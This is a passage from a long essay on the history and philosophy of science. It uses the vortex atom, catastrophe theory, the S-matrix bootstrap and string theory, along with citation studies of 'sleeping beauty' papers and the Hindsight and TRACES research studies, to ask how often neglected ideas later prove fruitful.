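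Helge Kragh's history of the theory, *The Vortex Atom* (2002), counts more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists who worked on vortices in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, most of them trained at Cambridge. J. J. Thomson, who was not related to Kelvin (William Thomson), came closest to chemistry in a prize essay published in 1883. He found that at most six equal vortices can circle a common centre and stay in formation when disturbed. If each chemical bond needs one vortex, no atom in a gas should hold more than six others, and six was the highest number chemists then knew of, in tungsten chloride. (In 1930 they made a gas with seven, iodine heptafluoride.) But the scheme gave nitrogen only one bond, although it holds three hydrogen atoms in ammonia.

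J. J. Thomson also worked out how a gas of vortex rings would behave. A ring grows and slows down when it gains energy, so the molecules of a hot gas should move more slowly than those of a cold one. Osborne Reynolds objected that sound travels faster in hot air, and that it cannot outrun the molecules that carry it. George FitzGerald, who liked the theory, pointed out in 1896 that a mercury atom is 200 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. Its ring would therefore have to be 14 times as wide and its volume about 2,800 times as great, which disagreed with experiment.

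FitzGerald responded by suggesting other shapes, such as thick rings, spheres and worm-like vortices. By then the theory had lost the rigidity that Maxwell had admired. As Kragh points out, it could have accommodated any atomic weight for chlorine, so the actual weight was no evidence for it.

Gravity was even harder to explain. Tait had written in 1876 that physicists must reject the theory at once if somebody showed that it could not explain gravity. The most serious attempt, by William Hicks, used pulsating hollow vortices and implied a second kind of matter that repels the ordinary kind. Kelvin had spent years trying to prove that a simple vortex ring is stable, but by about 1887 he had concluded that it isn't. *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (2019) mentions a suggestion that he might have done better with an analogy to magnetic fields, where stable knots do exist. Kelvin later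 wrote to an American physicist, "With great regret I abandon the idea that a mere configuration of motion suffices".

No result refuted the vortex theory. People stopped working on it because it made no progress in explaining real matter, which Kragh calls "abandonment by exhaustion". A common account is that a single experiment disproved it. *Kelvin knots in superconducting state* (2018), for example, states that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley falsified the theory when they ruled out the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But Michelson himself still called the theory "most promising" in 1903, and thought it "ought to be true even if it is not".

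The main by-product was in mathematics. Tait needed many different knots to account for the elements, so he began to classify them in 1876. The later parts of his work, from 1884 and 1885, do not mention vortex atoms. *Topology and physics*, a historical essay, notes that he left many results unproved, and mathematicians settled the best known of these "Tait conjectures" about a century later. Physicists have also returned to the idea of stable knots. *Tying knots in particle physics* (2024) shows that they can exist in a model of elementary particles, and *Quantum Knots that Never Come Untied* (2024) finds that they can exist, in theory, in a quantum fluid. Neither work revives the claim that each element is a different knot.

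In 1904, J. J. Thomson reused his stability calculations for the vortex atom in a model of an atom built from electrons, which Ernest Rutherford's nuclear atom soon replaced. The vortex atom therefore did contribute to later physics, but only a little for thirty years of work. As a theory of the elements, it had failed by 1900 and has not been revived as of 2026.

### Catastrophe theory

In a 1972 book, the French mathematician René Thom published a general theory of how a smooth change in causes can produce a sudden change in the effect. For example, when a strip of cardboard is squeezed between two fingers until it bows upward and then pressed in the middle, it gives a little before it suddenly snaps downward.

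For the cardboard, let x be how far the strip bends, a the sideways push on it, and b the amount by which the squeeze exceeds what is needed to make it buckle. With suitable units, the strip's energy close to the point of buckling is

V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

The strip can rest only where V has no slope, which means that

x³ − bx − a = 0

If b is negative, there is one solution for every push, and the strip bends smoothly. Squeezing harder raises b. When b is 3, the equation has three solutions for any push between −2 and 2, and the middle one is unstable. A strip that starts at x = −2 under a push of −2 creeps up to x = −1 as the push slowly rises to 2. Any further push makes it jump to x = 2, and it stays on that side until the push has fallen all the way back to −2. On a graph of a against b, the jumps happen along the curve 27a² = 4b³, which has a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin, so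 Thom's followers called this the cusp catastrophe.

Thom's theorem made the cusp seem important well beyond the cardboard model. If a system settles where some smooth function is lowest, and depends on no more than four control factors, its jumps will typically have one of seven shapes. With two factors, the cusp is the most complicated. Scientists could apparently know the shape of a jump without knowing its mechanism, an exciting prospect for biology and social science, where hardly anyone had equations to start from.

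In *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article in *Scientific American*, the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman used the cusp to model aggression in dogs. Rage and fear are the controls, and behaviour runs from flight to attack. An enraged dog that slowly becomes more frightened keeps attacking until it suddenly flees. Zeeman modelled wars in the same way, with threat and cost as the controls. For stock-market crashes, the controls were the demand for shares and the proportion of shares held by speculators. For anorexia he used the butterfly, a shape with four controls, one of which was a therapist's reassurance.

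Some of this could be tested. According to the model, a territorial fish fleeing home should turn to fight only once it is quite close to its nest, but a fish already chasing an intruder should continue the chase farther from the nest. Zeeman conceded that his models described behaviour without yet explaining it, but he thought the theory might provide a mathematical language for the "inexact" sciences, and that its most important uses might be there.

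Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler replied with a hundred-page critique, *Catastrophe theory as applied to the social and biological sciences* (1978). *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, another 1978 article, quotes from a "widely circulated preprint" of the critique from February 1977. In a shortened version, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, their main example is a model of war by Zeeman and a colleague. They argue that the model's catastrophes only restate that sudden changes happen, that its hypotheses are ambiguous or far-fetched, and that simpler mathematics would do better. They also call Thom's theorem "inherently uninformative" for applications.

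The dog illustrates this last objection. The theorem gives the shape of the jump only up to a smooth stretching of the scales, and rage has no natural scale. It therefore cannot be used to predict how much fear will make the dog run, only that at some point the dog may run suddenly, which was already known. The theorem also requires a function that the dog's brain minimizes or maximizes, and nobody had found one. Zeeman suggested that resting states of the brain might play this role, but he admitted that brains also have cyclic states, which the seven shapes don't cover.

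The theorem's conditions matter even in physics. Zeeman listed the boiling of liquids as a cusp, with density as x and the tip of the cusp at the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Setting a to zero in the equation gives x = ±√b, so when the temperature is a hundred times closer to the critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour should be ten times smaller. In real fluids it is only about 4.5 times smaller, and well before 1976 measurements had shown that the square root was wrong. Close to the critical point, density fluctuates randomly at every scale, and the smooth function that the theorem assumes no longer exists.

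The theory survives mostly in subjects where such a function was available from the start. The bright curve that sunlight makes on the surface of a cup of coffee has a cusp, and the theorem correctly limits the kinds of points where such curves can meet or turn. Engineers can use it to analyze buckling, and mathematicians have extended the classification far beyond seven shapes. Some psychologists still fit cusps to data, but the theory never became the standard framework in their field.

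In *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, Boutot (1993) accepts that the theory's practical results are limited but argues that people should also judge it by its philosophical implications, because it belongs to a kind of science that is more about understanding reality than acting on it. This argument is close to the understanding-first criterion and shows a weakness in it. Kelvin could have said much the same about the vortex atom, which gave its supporters a strong sense of understanding matter but was wrong about what matter is.

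### The S-matrix bootstrap

In the early 1960s physicists had a very accurate quantum theory of electricity and light, but none of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. They calculated electrical effects as a sum of terms, each roughly a hundred times smaller than the last, but with the strong force the terms grew. Accelerators also kept producing new strongly interacting particles, called hadrons, and giving each one its own fundamental field seemed hopeless. Geoffrey Chew, at Berkeley, concluded that physicists should give up field theory for the strong force.

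Chew wanted to work only with the S matrix, a table of complex numbers whose squared magnitudes are the probabilities of each outcome when particles collide. The probabilities must add up to one. The entries must also be analytic, meaning that they vary with energy and angle in a particularly smooth way, a condition connected with the fact that causes precede effects. Chew also conjectured that hadrons produce the forces that hold hadrons together, an idea called the bootstrap. For example, two pions can attract each other by exchanging a rho meson, and this attraction can briefly bind them into a rho meson. The rho that comes out of the calculation must have the same mass as the rho that went in. Chew hoped that if physicists imposed such conditions on all hadrons at once, only one solution would remain, and it would match the real world. No hadron would be more elementary than any other,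 which Chew called "nuclear democracy".

David Gross, a student of Chew's who later helped to find the correct theory, describes in *Asymptotic Freedom and the Emergence of QCD* how popular this approach was. It rested on solid principles and offered an alternative to a method that had stopped working. It also had some successes. When physicists plotted the spins of hadrons against the squares of their masses, the points lay close to straight, parallel lines, as the related theory of Regge poles suggested. But there was an obvious gap. *From S-matrix theory to strings* (2024) quotes Chew admitting that he could not see how electrons and light would emerge from the approach's principles.

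Experiments at Stanford in the late 1960s then showed that electrons fired at protons bounce off something small inside. This made it hard to keep treating quarks, the proposed constituents of hadrons, as a mathematical convenience. In 1973 physicists formulated quantum chromodynamics (QCD), a field theory of quarks. Its force weakens at short distances, so the terms of the sum shrink there and the old method works after all. John Schwarz, another of Chew's students, concedes in *The Early History of String Theory and Supersymmetry* (2012) that Chew and his colleagues were wrong to reject field theory. The mistake led to wasted calculations and, as Gross recalls, to a generation of young theorists raised at Berkeley "ignorant of field theory".

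The idea returned in a different subject, the study of critical points, where catastrophe theory had failed. A fluid at its critical point looks statistically the same at every magnification, and physicists describe it with a conformal field theory. They can calculate how the fluctuations at four points are related by combining the points in pairs. There are several ways to do this, and all must give the same answer. Since about 2008 physicists have used computers to discard every set of numbers for which the answers cannot agree. For ordinary fluids only a tiny range survives. In that range, the density difference between liquid and vapour is proportional to the distance from the critical temperature raised to the power 0.3264. Catastrophe theory's cusp gives 0.5, and experiments give about 0.33. The same calculation applies to certain magnets, because they share the fluid's critical behaviour.

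*Physics of the Analytic S-Matrix* (2023) calls this a "great success story", although it describes Chew's original dream as far too ambitious. *Explorations in the Space of S-Matrices* (2022) explains that the success led some physicists to return to the S matrix itself. They now use consistency to map which theories are possible, rather than expecting it to single out one. The new method keeps the most distinctive part of Chew's frame, the strategy of getting numbers out of consistency alone, but it shares little else with the old one, and fluids at their critical points were never Chew's subject.

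Physicists could reasonably see the bootstrap as the best hope for a theory of the strong force in 1963 and as a dead end in 1975. As a complete theory of that force, it is still a dead end. But physicists later used the method to calculate important results, which no one in 1975 had a good way to predict.

### String theory, which is still open

The bootstrap also led to string theory. Hadrons fall on straight lines in the plots, as they would if they were spinning strings, because a string's spin grows in proportion to the square of its mass. Around 1970 several physicists developed this picture into a theory of the strong force, but it predicted a massless particle with two units of spin, which no hadron experiment had found. Most physicists dropped strings when QCD became the accepted theory. In 1974, however, Schwarz and Joël Scherk pointed out that a quantum theory of gravity needs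 just such a particle, and proposed that strings describe gravity and everything else.

The best argument for string theory is that it predicts gravity without assuming it. Combining gravity with quantum theory by ordinary methods gives infinities that physicists cannot remove, which string theory seems to avoid. In 1996 string theorists counted the internal states of certain idealized black holes and got exactly the entropy that earlier, different arguments had implied. String theory has also let physicists turn some hard calculations about strongly interacting particles into easier ones about gravity, and it has led to new results in pure mathematics.

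Critics such as the physicist Lee Smolin argue that, after decades of work, string theory has made no experimentally confirmed prediction that other theories do not also make. In most versions, the strings are so small that seeing them directly would take about a million billion times the energy of the largest accelerator. The theory also requires extra dimensions of space, and there may be 10⁵⁰⁰ or more ways to curl them up, each with different particles and forces. Many string theorists hoped that the Large Hadron Collider would find the partner particles that the theory suggests. It has found none so far, but this doesn't refute the theory because the theory does not fix their masses.

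Kragh compares string theory with the vortex atom. Vortex theorists could not calculate the properties of a hydrogen atom, and string theorists have not managed to calculate those of the electron. In 1998 the string theorist Edward Witten said that in his most optimistic moments he imagined that "any day, the final form of the theory might drop out of the sky". Kragh finds much the same hopes among the Victorian vortex theorists.

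The comparison is fair for the hopes behind the two theories but less so for their results. Kelvin never showed that his atoms were stable, whereas string theory has passed several demanding tests of internal consistency. These tests are good evidence that the mathematics is sound, but they provide little evidence about whether the world is made of strings. String theory already supplies useful calculating techniques, but in more than fifty years it has not proved decisive as a theory of nature, and nobody can yet say whether it will.

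### How the failures looked at the time

In their early years these frames looked much like ones that succeeded. Each started from something well established, such as Helmholtz's theorem about whirls, Thom's about jumps, or the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Each also had an early match with the facts that was striking enough to encourage people. Their difficulties were no worse than some that successful frames survived, such as the trouble the kinetic theory of gases had with specific heats. Silas Holman wrote in 1898 that the vortex atom's failure to account for several kinds of phenomena was "no disproof", and the same rule would have served well for the kinetic theory.

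The amount of research on the vortex theory of atoms was also a poor guide to whether the theory was succeeding. In 1873 Maxwell complained that nobody except Kelvin was working on vortices, and ten years later the subject was flourishing. But most of the new work was on mathematical problems about fluids, which people could solve and publish whether or not atoms were vortices. A young mathematician at Cambridge in 1885 would have seen steady progress, even though the theory was no closer to explaining hydrogen.

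The usual defence was to ask for more time. "The Vortex-theory is still in its infancy," the physicist Donald MacAlister wrote in 1883. "We must give it a little time." Kelvin gave up the theory about four years later. In 1783, a supporter of Daniel Bernoulli's theory of gases could have made the same request. That theory had produced no results in 45 years, and Maxwell's successful prediction was still 77 years away.

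## How often does a neglected idea turn out to matter?

Daniel Bernoulli's theory of gases and the vortex atom both went decades without an important result, and only Bernoulli's theory later turned out to matter. People who defend an unproven idea tend to cite cases like Bernoulli's, which show that an idea can matter after a long wait. These cases can't show how often that happens, because historians seldom write about neglected ideas that never proved useful.

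### The missing failures

This problem came up in 2025 in the comments on Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations*, in an exchange between a critic whose account is now anonymous and a reader called aysja. The critic thinks people outside mathematics draw the wrong lesson from the famous cases in which mathematicians developed something for its beauty and scientists later found a use for it. People hear about those cases because they make good stories, but not about the far larger number of elegant structures that nobody has ever applied and, in the critic's view, nobody ever will. The same problem arises in physics, where scientists found compact laws that describe the world very well, but infinitely many equally compact sets of rules describe nothing.

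aysja agreed that the selection effect exists but denied that it settles much. Most experiments are forgotten too, and nobody concludes from this that scientists should stop doing them. A success rate also leaves out how much the successes are worth. aysja listed ideas that came largely from thinking, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are made of an "aperiodic crystal", a large, orderly molecule whose parts don't simply repeat. In aysja's judgement, such ideas account for a very large share of all scientific progress, so even a low success rate could be worth accepting.

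The critic replied that an experiment with a negative result is useful because it rules something out, whereas someone who only proves theorems about a model can keep proving correct ones for years without learning that the model describes nothing real. This is a good answer, but many forgotten experiments were badly designed or uninteresting and ruled out nothing. The critic also argued that the ideas on aysja's list succeeded only because scientists later tested and corrected them. That is true of most of the list, but the ideas had to exist before anyone could test them.

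Altair thought the critic had read too much into the essay's remarks about experiments. In the same thread under *Agent foundations*, Altair described worrying constantly about whether a conjecture's assumptions match reality, and promised to look for applications once there was a theory with strong claims. After a little over three years of work there was no such theory, and Altair would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

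Any success rate also depends on which ideas one counts. The critic quoted an old exchange about two imaginary groups of early astronomers. One group is sure that the planets follow a simple rule and wrongly picks circles, but is still closer to the truth than the other, which thinks nature is too messy for any rule. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had answered that the same confidence in simple rules would serve people badly if they were studying happiness or which start-ups succeed. Ngo then joined the thread to report a dramatic change of mind, and now thinks that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Nobody in the discussion had a neutral way to decide whether a theory of agents is more like a theory of planets or a theory of start-ups.

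### An invented example

The size of the selection effect is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented. Suppose that 1% of new frames are fruitful, and that 30% of the fruitful frames and 90% of the others show no early use. Out of 10,000 frames, the counts are then as follows:

| | No early use | Early use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitful | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not fruitful | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
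| Total | 8,940 | 1,060 | 10,000 |

A frame with no early use has about a 0.34% chance of being fruitful (30 in 8,940), compared with about 6.6% (70 in 1,060) for a frame with an early use.

Among these frames, 30% of the fruitful ones had no early use, but the fraction of frames with no early use that proved fruitful is about ninety times smaller. Someone deciding whether to work on a frame needs the second number. A historian who knew all these frames could write an accurate book about thirty great ideas that looked useless at first, and readers who confused the two fractions might conclude from it that early uselessness is no bad sign.

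Early uselessness counts against a frame here because it is three times as common among unfruitful frames as among fruitful ones (90% against 30%). It cuts the odds that a frame is fruitful to a third, from 1 to 99 down to 1 to 297. The odds would also fall to a third if one frame in ten were fruitful, or one in a million. The conclusion would reverse only if fruitful frames were *less* likely than the others to have an early use. This is possible, since a deep idea might take longer to work out than a shallow one made to fit a current problem. But depth doesn't always cause delay, as Lagrange, Shannon and Turing all gave their first readers something they could use straight away.

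The table can also be used to consider aysja's point about the value of successes. If every frame costs the same to pursue, a funder who backs all the frames with no early use pays for 298 per success, while one who backs all the frames with an early use pays for about 15. Late successes would have to be worth about twenty times as much as early ones, on average, to make up the difference. Some may be, since general relativity and quantum mechanics are hard to value. But we can't infer the average from famous cases, because people are more likely to remember a late success if it was enormous.

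### Papers that wake up late

Researchers have counted how often neglected papers become popular, using databases that record most modern scientific papers and which later papers cite them. They counted papers because nobody has a list of all the frames scientists have proposed.

Eugene Garfield, who founded the *Science Citation Index*, took up the question in 1970. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) recounts that he eventually settled on a test for "delayed recognition", under which a paper should have at most ten citations ten years after publication and ten times as many after twenty. Garfield later lost faith in the idea. In 2004 he and Wolfgang Glänzel examined about half a million papers from the 1980 index and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition was an exception. Excluding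 self-citations, it received ten citations in its first 25 years and began to attract regular attention only in 2007.

Also in 2004, Anthony van Raan of Leiden University named such papers "sleeping beauties", and the name caught on. He measures how long a paper sleeps, how deeply (its citations per year while asleep), and how often it is cited in a set period after waking. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) is a large survey of papers published since 1980. In its main test, a paper is asleep if it averages at most one citation a year for ten years, excluding self-citations. It wakes if it averages at least five a year over the next ten.

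| Field | Papers that slept for ten years | Papers that then woke | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1,035,533 | 389 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Chemistry | 1,168,181 | 265 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Engineering and computer science | 1,155,532 | 367 | 1 in 3,100 |

Five citations a year is a low threshold for counting a neglected paper as rediscovered. If the threshold is ten a year, only 41 of the physics papers count, and if it is twenty, only seven do. One of the more dramatic cases is a 1994 theoretical paper on flat, honeycomb-shaped sheets of silicon atoms. Hardly anyone cited it for almost fifteen years. Then research on graphene, which has the same structure in carbon, became fashionable, and the paper's citations rose steeply.

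*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) used a shorter sleep of five years. It found 5,247 medical papers that woke and about 4.3 million that did not, or roughly 1 in 800. Among papers from around 2000, doubling the length of sleep cut the number of awakenings by a factor of about eight.

The medical figures also give a real counterpart to the 30% in the invented table. Among medical papers published in 2000, 343 slept for five years and then woke, and 57% of these reached the most-cited tenth for that year. That tenth contained about 29,000 papers, so fewer than 1% of them had slept and woken in this way, whereas roughly six in ten of all medical papers sleep through their first five years. A slow start is therefore strong evidence that a paper will never be highly cited. It is weaker evidence that the paper is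 poor, because researchers tend to find and cite papers that others have already cited. The strict definition also leaves out papers that woke more gradually.

### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan's counts depend on thresholds that someone has to choose. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided this with a score that they could calculate for any paper. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measure how far the real record falls below the line:

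B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed over the years t = 0 to tₘ

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, tₘ is the year with the most citations, and cₘ is the number of citations in that year. The height of the line is ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀)t/tₘ. Dividing by cₜ reduces the score of a paper that people were already citing during its supposed neglect. A paper that peaks in its year of publication scores zero by definition.

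An imaginary paper gets no citations in years zero to nine and 20 in year ten, its peak. The line rises by two a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and they add up to a B of 90. If the paper goes uncited for twenty years before reaching the same peak, B is 190. A paper whose citations grow by two a year up to the same peak scores zero, because it never falls below the line.

Ke and colleagues scored about 22.4 million papers from the sciences and social sciences, some more than a century old, for delayed recognition. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces has the highest score, 11,600; its citations rose sharply in 2002. A 1958 paper on making graphite oxide ranks second, with a similar rise in 2007, and Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data is also among the top scorers. Of the thousand highest-scoring papers,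 about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field. For example, Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a conflict in a small group went nearly unnoticed for about thirty years, then became famous because network researchers needed a small, real social network to test their methods on.

Ke and colleagues' conclusion that sleeping beauties are not exceptional can be consistent with van Raan's figure of 1 in 2,700. Scores decline smoothly from the highest to the lowest, with no gap that separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, but high scores are rare. A B score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, and the top thousand papers make up 1 in 22,000. The study does rule out that long delays are just noise. When the researchers randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, the highest score was 30, whereas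 one real physics paper, from 1951, scored 1,722.

### Attention is not use

Citations measure attention, and many of the top-scoring papers were useful long before they were widely cited. Freundlich's and Pearson's papers were rarely cited in the database for about a century. During that time, chemistry textbooks carried Freundlich's equation, and statisticians used Pearson's method, known as principal component analysis, without necessarily citing him. Robert Gallager's codes of 1960 could correct errors from the start, but hardly anyone followed them up for thirty years. Most of the top fifteen papers describe a method, a material or a formula that a contemporary could have used at once, so their delays resemble Mendel's more than Minkowski's.

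Thirteen of those fifteen papers began to be cited often between 1994 and 2007. That many neglected papers are unlikely to have independently proved their worth in the same period. Growth in research on tiny particles and thin films probably explains several cases, and online access to old journals may have made it easier to cite the original source of a familiar method.

The paper in the top fifteen closest to a reframing is by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. In 1935 they argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete, because measuring one particle seems to fix the properties of another far away. The citation measure dates the paper's awakening to 1994, 59 years after publication. Its latency was only 29 years, however, because in 1964 John Bell turned the argument into an inequality that experimenters could test.

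Ideas can also attract attention years before their most important use, or without proving useful at all. Physicists read Minkowski at once, and mathematicians knew Hamilton's essays within two years, so neither would obviously count as a sleeping beauty, although the most important use of each reframing came years later. Dozens of papers on the vortex atom cited one another while the theory made no progress.

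Most failures also remain uncounted. Ke and colleagues left out every paper with no citations, which removed about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the main database. Van Raan's totals do include papers whose citations never picked up, but nobody has separated the ideas that failed from the modest results that were never meant to change anything. Engineers may also use a paper without publishing anything that cites it, so the paper looks neglected. The studies show that late popularity is rare, but they can't be used to fill in the invented table with real frames.

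### Hindsight and TRACES

Another way to study delay is to start with a working technology and trace the research behind it. In the 1960s, two groups funded by the American government did this and reached opposite conclusions about basic research.

The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight to find out what it was getting for its research money. Its teams examined twenty weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked and traced each piece to "events", meaning the conception of a new idea and the first work to test it. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), describes 710 events. Of the 686 that staff could classify by type of work, only 9% counted as research,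 and the rest were development and support. The staff found very little sign that recent undirected research, done to extend knowledge and not to solve an assigned problem, had directly improved the systems.

The teams counted only events after 1945, so their window was about twenty years at most. By their figures, results from basic research on an assigned problem were used in a weapon about nine years after the first idea, while some results from undirected research took twenty years or more. A missile designed around 1960 could therefore use plenty of directed research done after 1945 but hardly any undirected research from the same period.

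For *Project Hindsight*, reported in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson compared new weapons with ones in use 10 to 20 years before. They attributed the improvement to many innovations working together, only 10% of which had existed when the older system was designed. But this comparison excluded whatever the old and new systems had in common. Both generations of missile obeyed Newton's laws and depended on Maxwell's theory of electricity, so the study could not count either theory among the innovations.

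The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of scientific knowledge as a whole, and thought it unlikely that anyone ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. Wave mechanics dates from 1926, so it fell outside the period studied, as did Hamilton's mechanics, which Schrödinger had used to find it.

Several scientists wrote to *Science* to complain that the window was too short. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, had commissioned its own study from a research institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive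 molecules in a frozen gas. The investigators concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, meaning research done for the sake of knowledge. Later accounts usually give the figures in the right-hand column below.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies studied | 20 military systems | 5 innovations |
| Events traced | 710 | about 340 |
| Look-back period | to 1945, about 20 years | about 50 years |
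| Basic or general research | 9% of events | about 70% of events |

The share of results credited to basic research depends on how far back a study looks, as a hypothetical device shows. Suppose the device goes on sale in 1965 and depends on twelve results from the previous fifty years. Six are engineering results from the 1950s and 1960s, and six are basic research from 1920, 1925, 1930, 1935, 1940 and 1953. Looking back to 1945 gives seven results, of which one, or 14%, is basic research. The share rises to half if the period starts in 1915, because all twelve results are then included. The twelve also depend on older discoveries, so if most of those were basic research, going back to 1800 would raise the share again. No starting date is correct, so neither study could have found a single correct figure for the contribution of basic research to a technology.

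How far back each study looked explains part of the difference between their results. The usual accounts of TRACES put the peak of nonmission research between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and a window like Hindsight's would have missed most of that research. But the studies also used different categories and examined different kinds of innovation. A new torpedo is an improvement on an old one, whereas the electron microscope was a new kind of instrument. The National Science Foundation may also have chosen innovations that were likely to make its work look good, just as the Department of Defense chose weapons.

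The two studies share a more basic limitation, because both looked only at technologies that worked. The Hindsight staff acknowledged this, but still assumed that other ways of managing research must fail at least slightly more often, though they had no failures to check this against. Even if 70% of the steps behind the contraceptive pill came from nonmission research, that doesn't show how often nonmission research leads to something useful, which is what a funder needs to know. The book about thirty great ideas has the same limitation, since it also starts from successes.

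### From patents back to papers

Modern databases also let researchers trace scientific articles forward to later patents. In 2017 the economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones connected 4.8 million American patents with 32 million scientific articles. They looked for the shortest chain of citations from each patent back to an article, and from each article forward to a patent. About 61% of patents led back to at least one article. Of the articles cited at least once, about 80% led forward to a patent, typically in two to four steps.

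That 80% shows that science and invention are closely connected, but a chain of citations is weak evidence that an invention made use of an article. If ten later articles cite an article, and ten more cite each of those, it has 110 descendants. If each descendant has only a 1% chance of being cited directly in a patent, and those chances are independent, the chance that a patent cites at least one of them is about 67%. With another generation of citations, a link to some patent is practically certain. Many of the citations will be passing mentions, so an article can be connected to an invention that would have been the same without it.

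Direct citations are more informative. Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi have since released open data on patents that cite scientific articles, including citations in the patent's body text, which earlier studies mostly missed. Even a direct citation doesn't prove the inventor needed the article, and many useful techniques never appear in a patent.

Patents show that some sleeping beauties were already in use. Van Raan found that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics were application-oriented. In medicine, van Raan and Winnink found that the share of sleeping beauties cited in a patent while other scientists were still ignoring them was growing exponentially. For these papers, counting only scientific citations makes the delay before their first use look longer than it was.

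## What separated fruitful frames from dead ends

Neglected work rarely turns out to matter, so anyone who wants to back an unproven frame needs a way to pick out the promising ones. Philosophers of science have proposed several criteria, which they usually illustrate with famous successes. The criteria look much weaker when the examples also include less successful frames, such as the vortex atom, catastrophe theory and the S-matrix bootstrap.

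### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true. Scientists who pursue it make it more precise, apply it to new cases and test what follows. James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1860 that the kinetic theory of gases predicted the wrong specific heats and that this overturned "the whole hypothesis", but he kept pursuing the theory for years.

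Deciding whether to pursue a theory and deciding whether to accept it call for different standards. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that an analogy or a rule of thumb is a poor reason to believe a theory but can be a good reason to spend a year working on it. A scientific community can also pursue several rival theories at once, but accepting more than one is awkward.

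Laudan's rule was to accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems, and to pursue the one currently solving them fastest. Suppose an old tradition has solved 200 problems, one of them in the past year, and a new one has solved six, four of them in the past year. Under this rule, scientists should accept the old tradition and work on the new one.

The standard objection to Laudan's rule is that nobody knows how to count problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* suggests that whether the motion of the planets is one problem or eight may depend on the tradition of the person counting. Duerr and Fischer add that a theory can progress slowly just because few people are working on it. By Laudan's rule, general relativity wasn't worth pursuing from about 1925 to 1955, when it stagnated while most physicists worked on other things,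 but it then revived strongly.

The rule disadvantages a frame even more when it hasn't enabled anything yet. Minkowski's spacetime had solved no new problems in 1908, so its rate of progress was zero, and the rule would have favoured almost any other work in physics. *What Should We Do in Science?* makes the related point that a field that relies on past success, and only continues its existing programmes, has no alternatives ready if its best theories run into problems.

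### What makes a theory promising

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, paid more attention to predictions than to problems. He judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share core assumptions. When an observation conflicts with one of the theories, its supporters keep the core and change something else. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) defended this practice, arguing that a refutation alone is not enough reason to drop a theory. One of his examples is William Prout's idea that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so atomic weights should be whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute it. A century after Prout, scientists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

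On Lakatos's account, a research programme is progressive if its new versions keep making new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away contrary evidence, or if the new predictions keep failing. Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet is a classic example of progress. Lakatos later accepted Elie Zahar's amendment that an already known fact can count as a new prediction if nobody designed the programme to explain it. General relativity therefore gets credit for explaining a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

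Lakatos had a separate complaint about Rudolf Carnap's work on the logic of evidence, which made no predictions. He thought a programme was degenerating if people ended up solving only problems they had created along the way. Carnap had set out to show how facts can support scientific theories, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each step raised new problems, and because Carnap solved some of them, the work looked busy and successful.

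Paul Feyerabend objected that these verdicts are either harmful or useless. If funders drop every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. If they may keep supporting such programmes, the verdict is no help in deciding what to do. Lakatos chose the second option, saying that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or funders, and that people could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, nobody has yet found a satisfactory answer to Feyerabend on Lakatos's behalf.

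The same article describes an embarrassing reversal. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining differences in average IQ scores between groups by their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn put that programme ahead by showing that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain.

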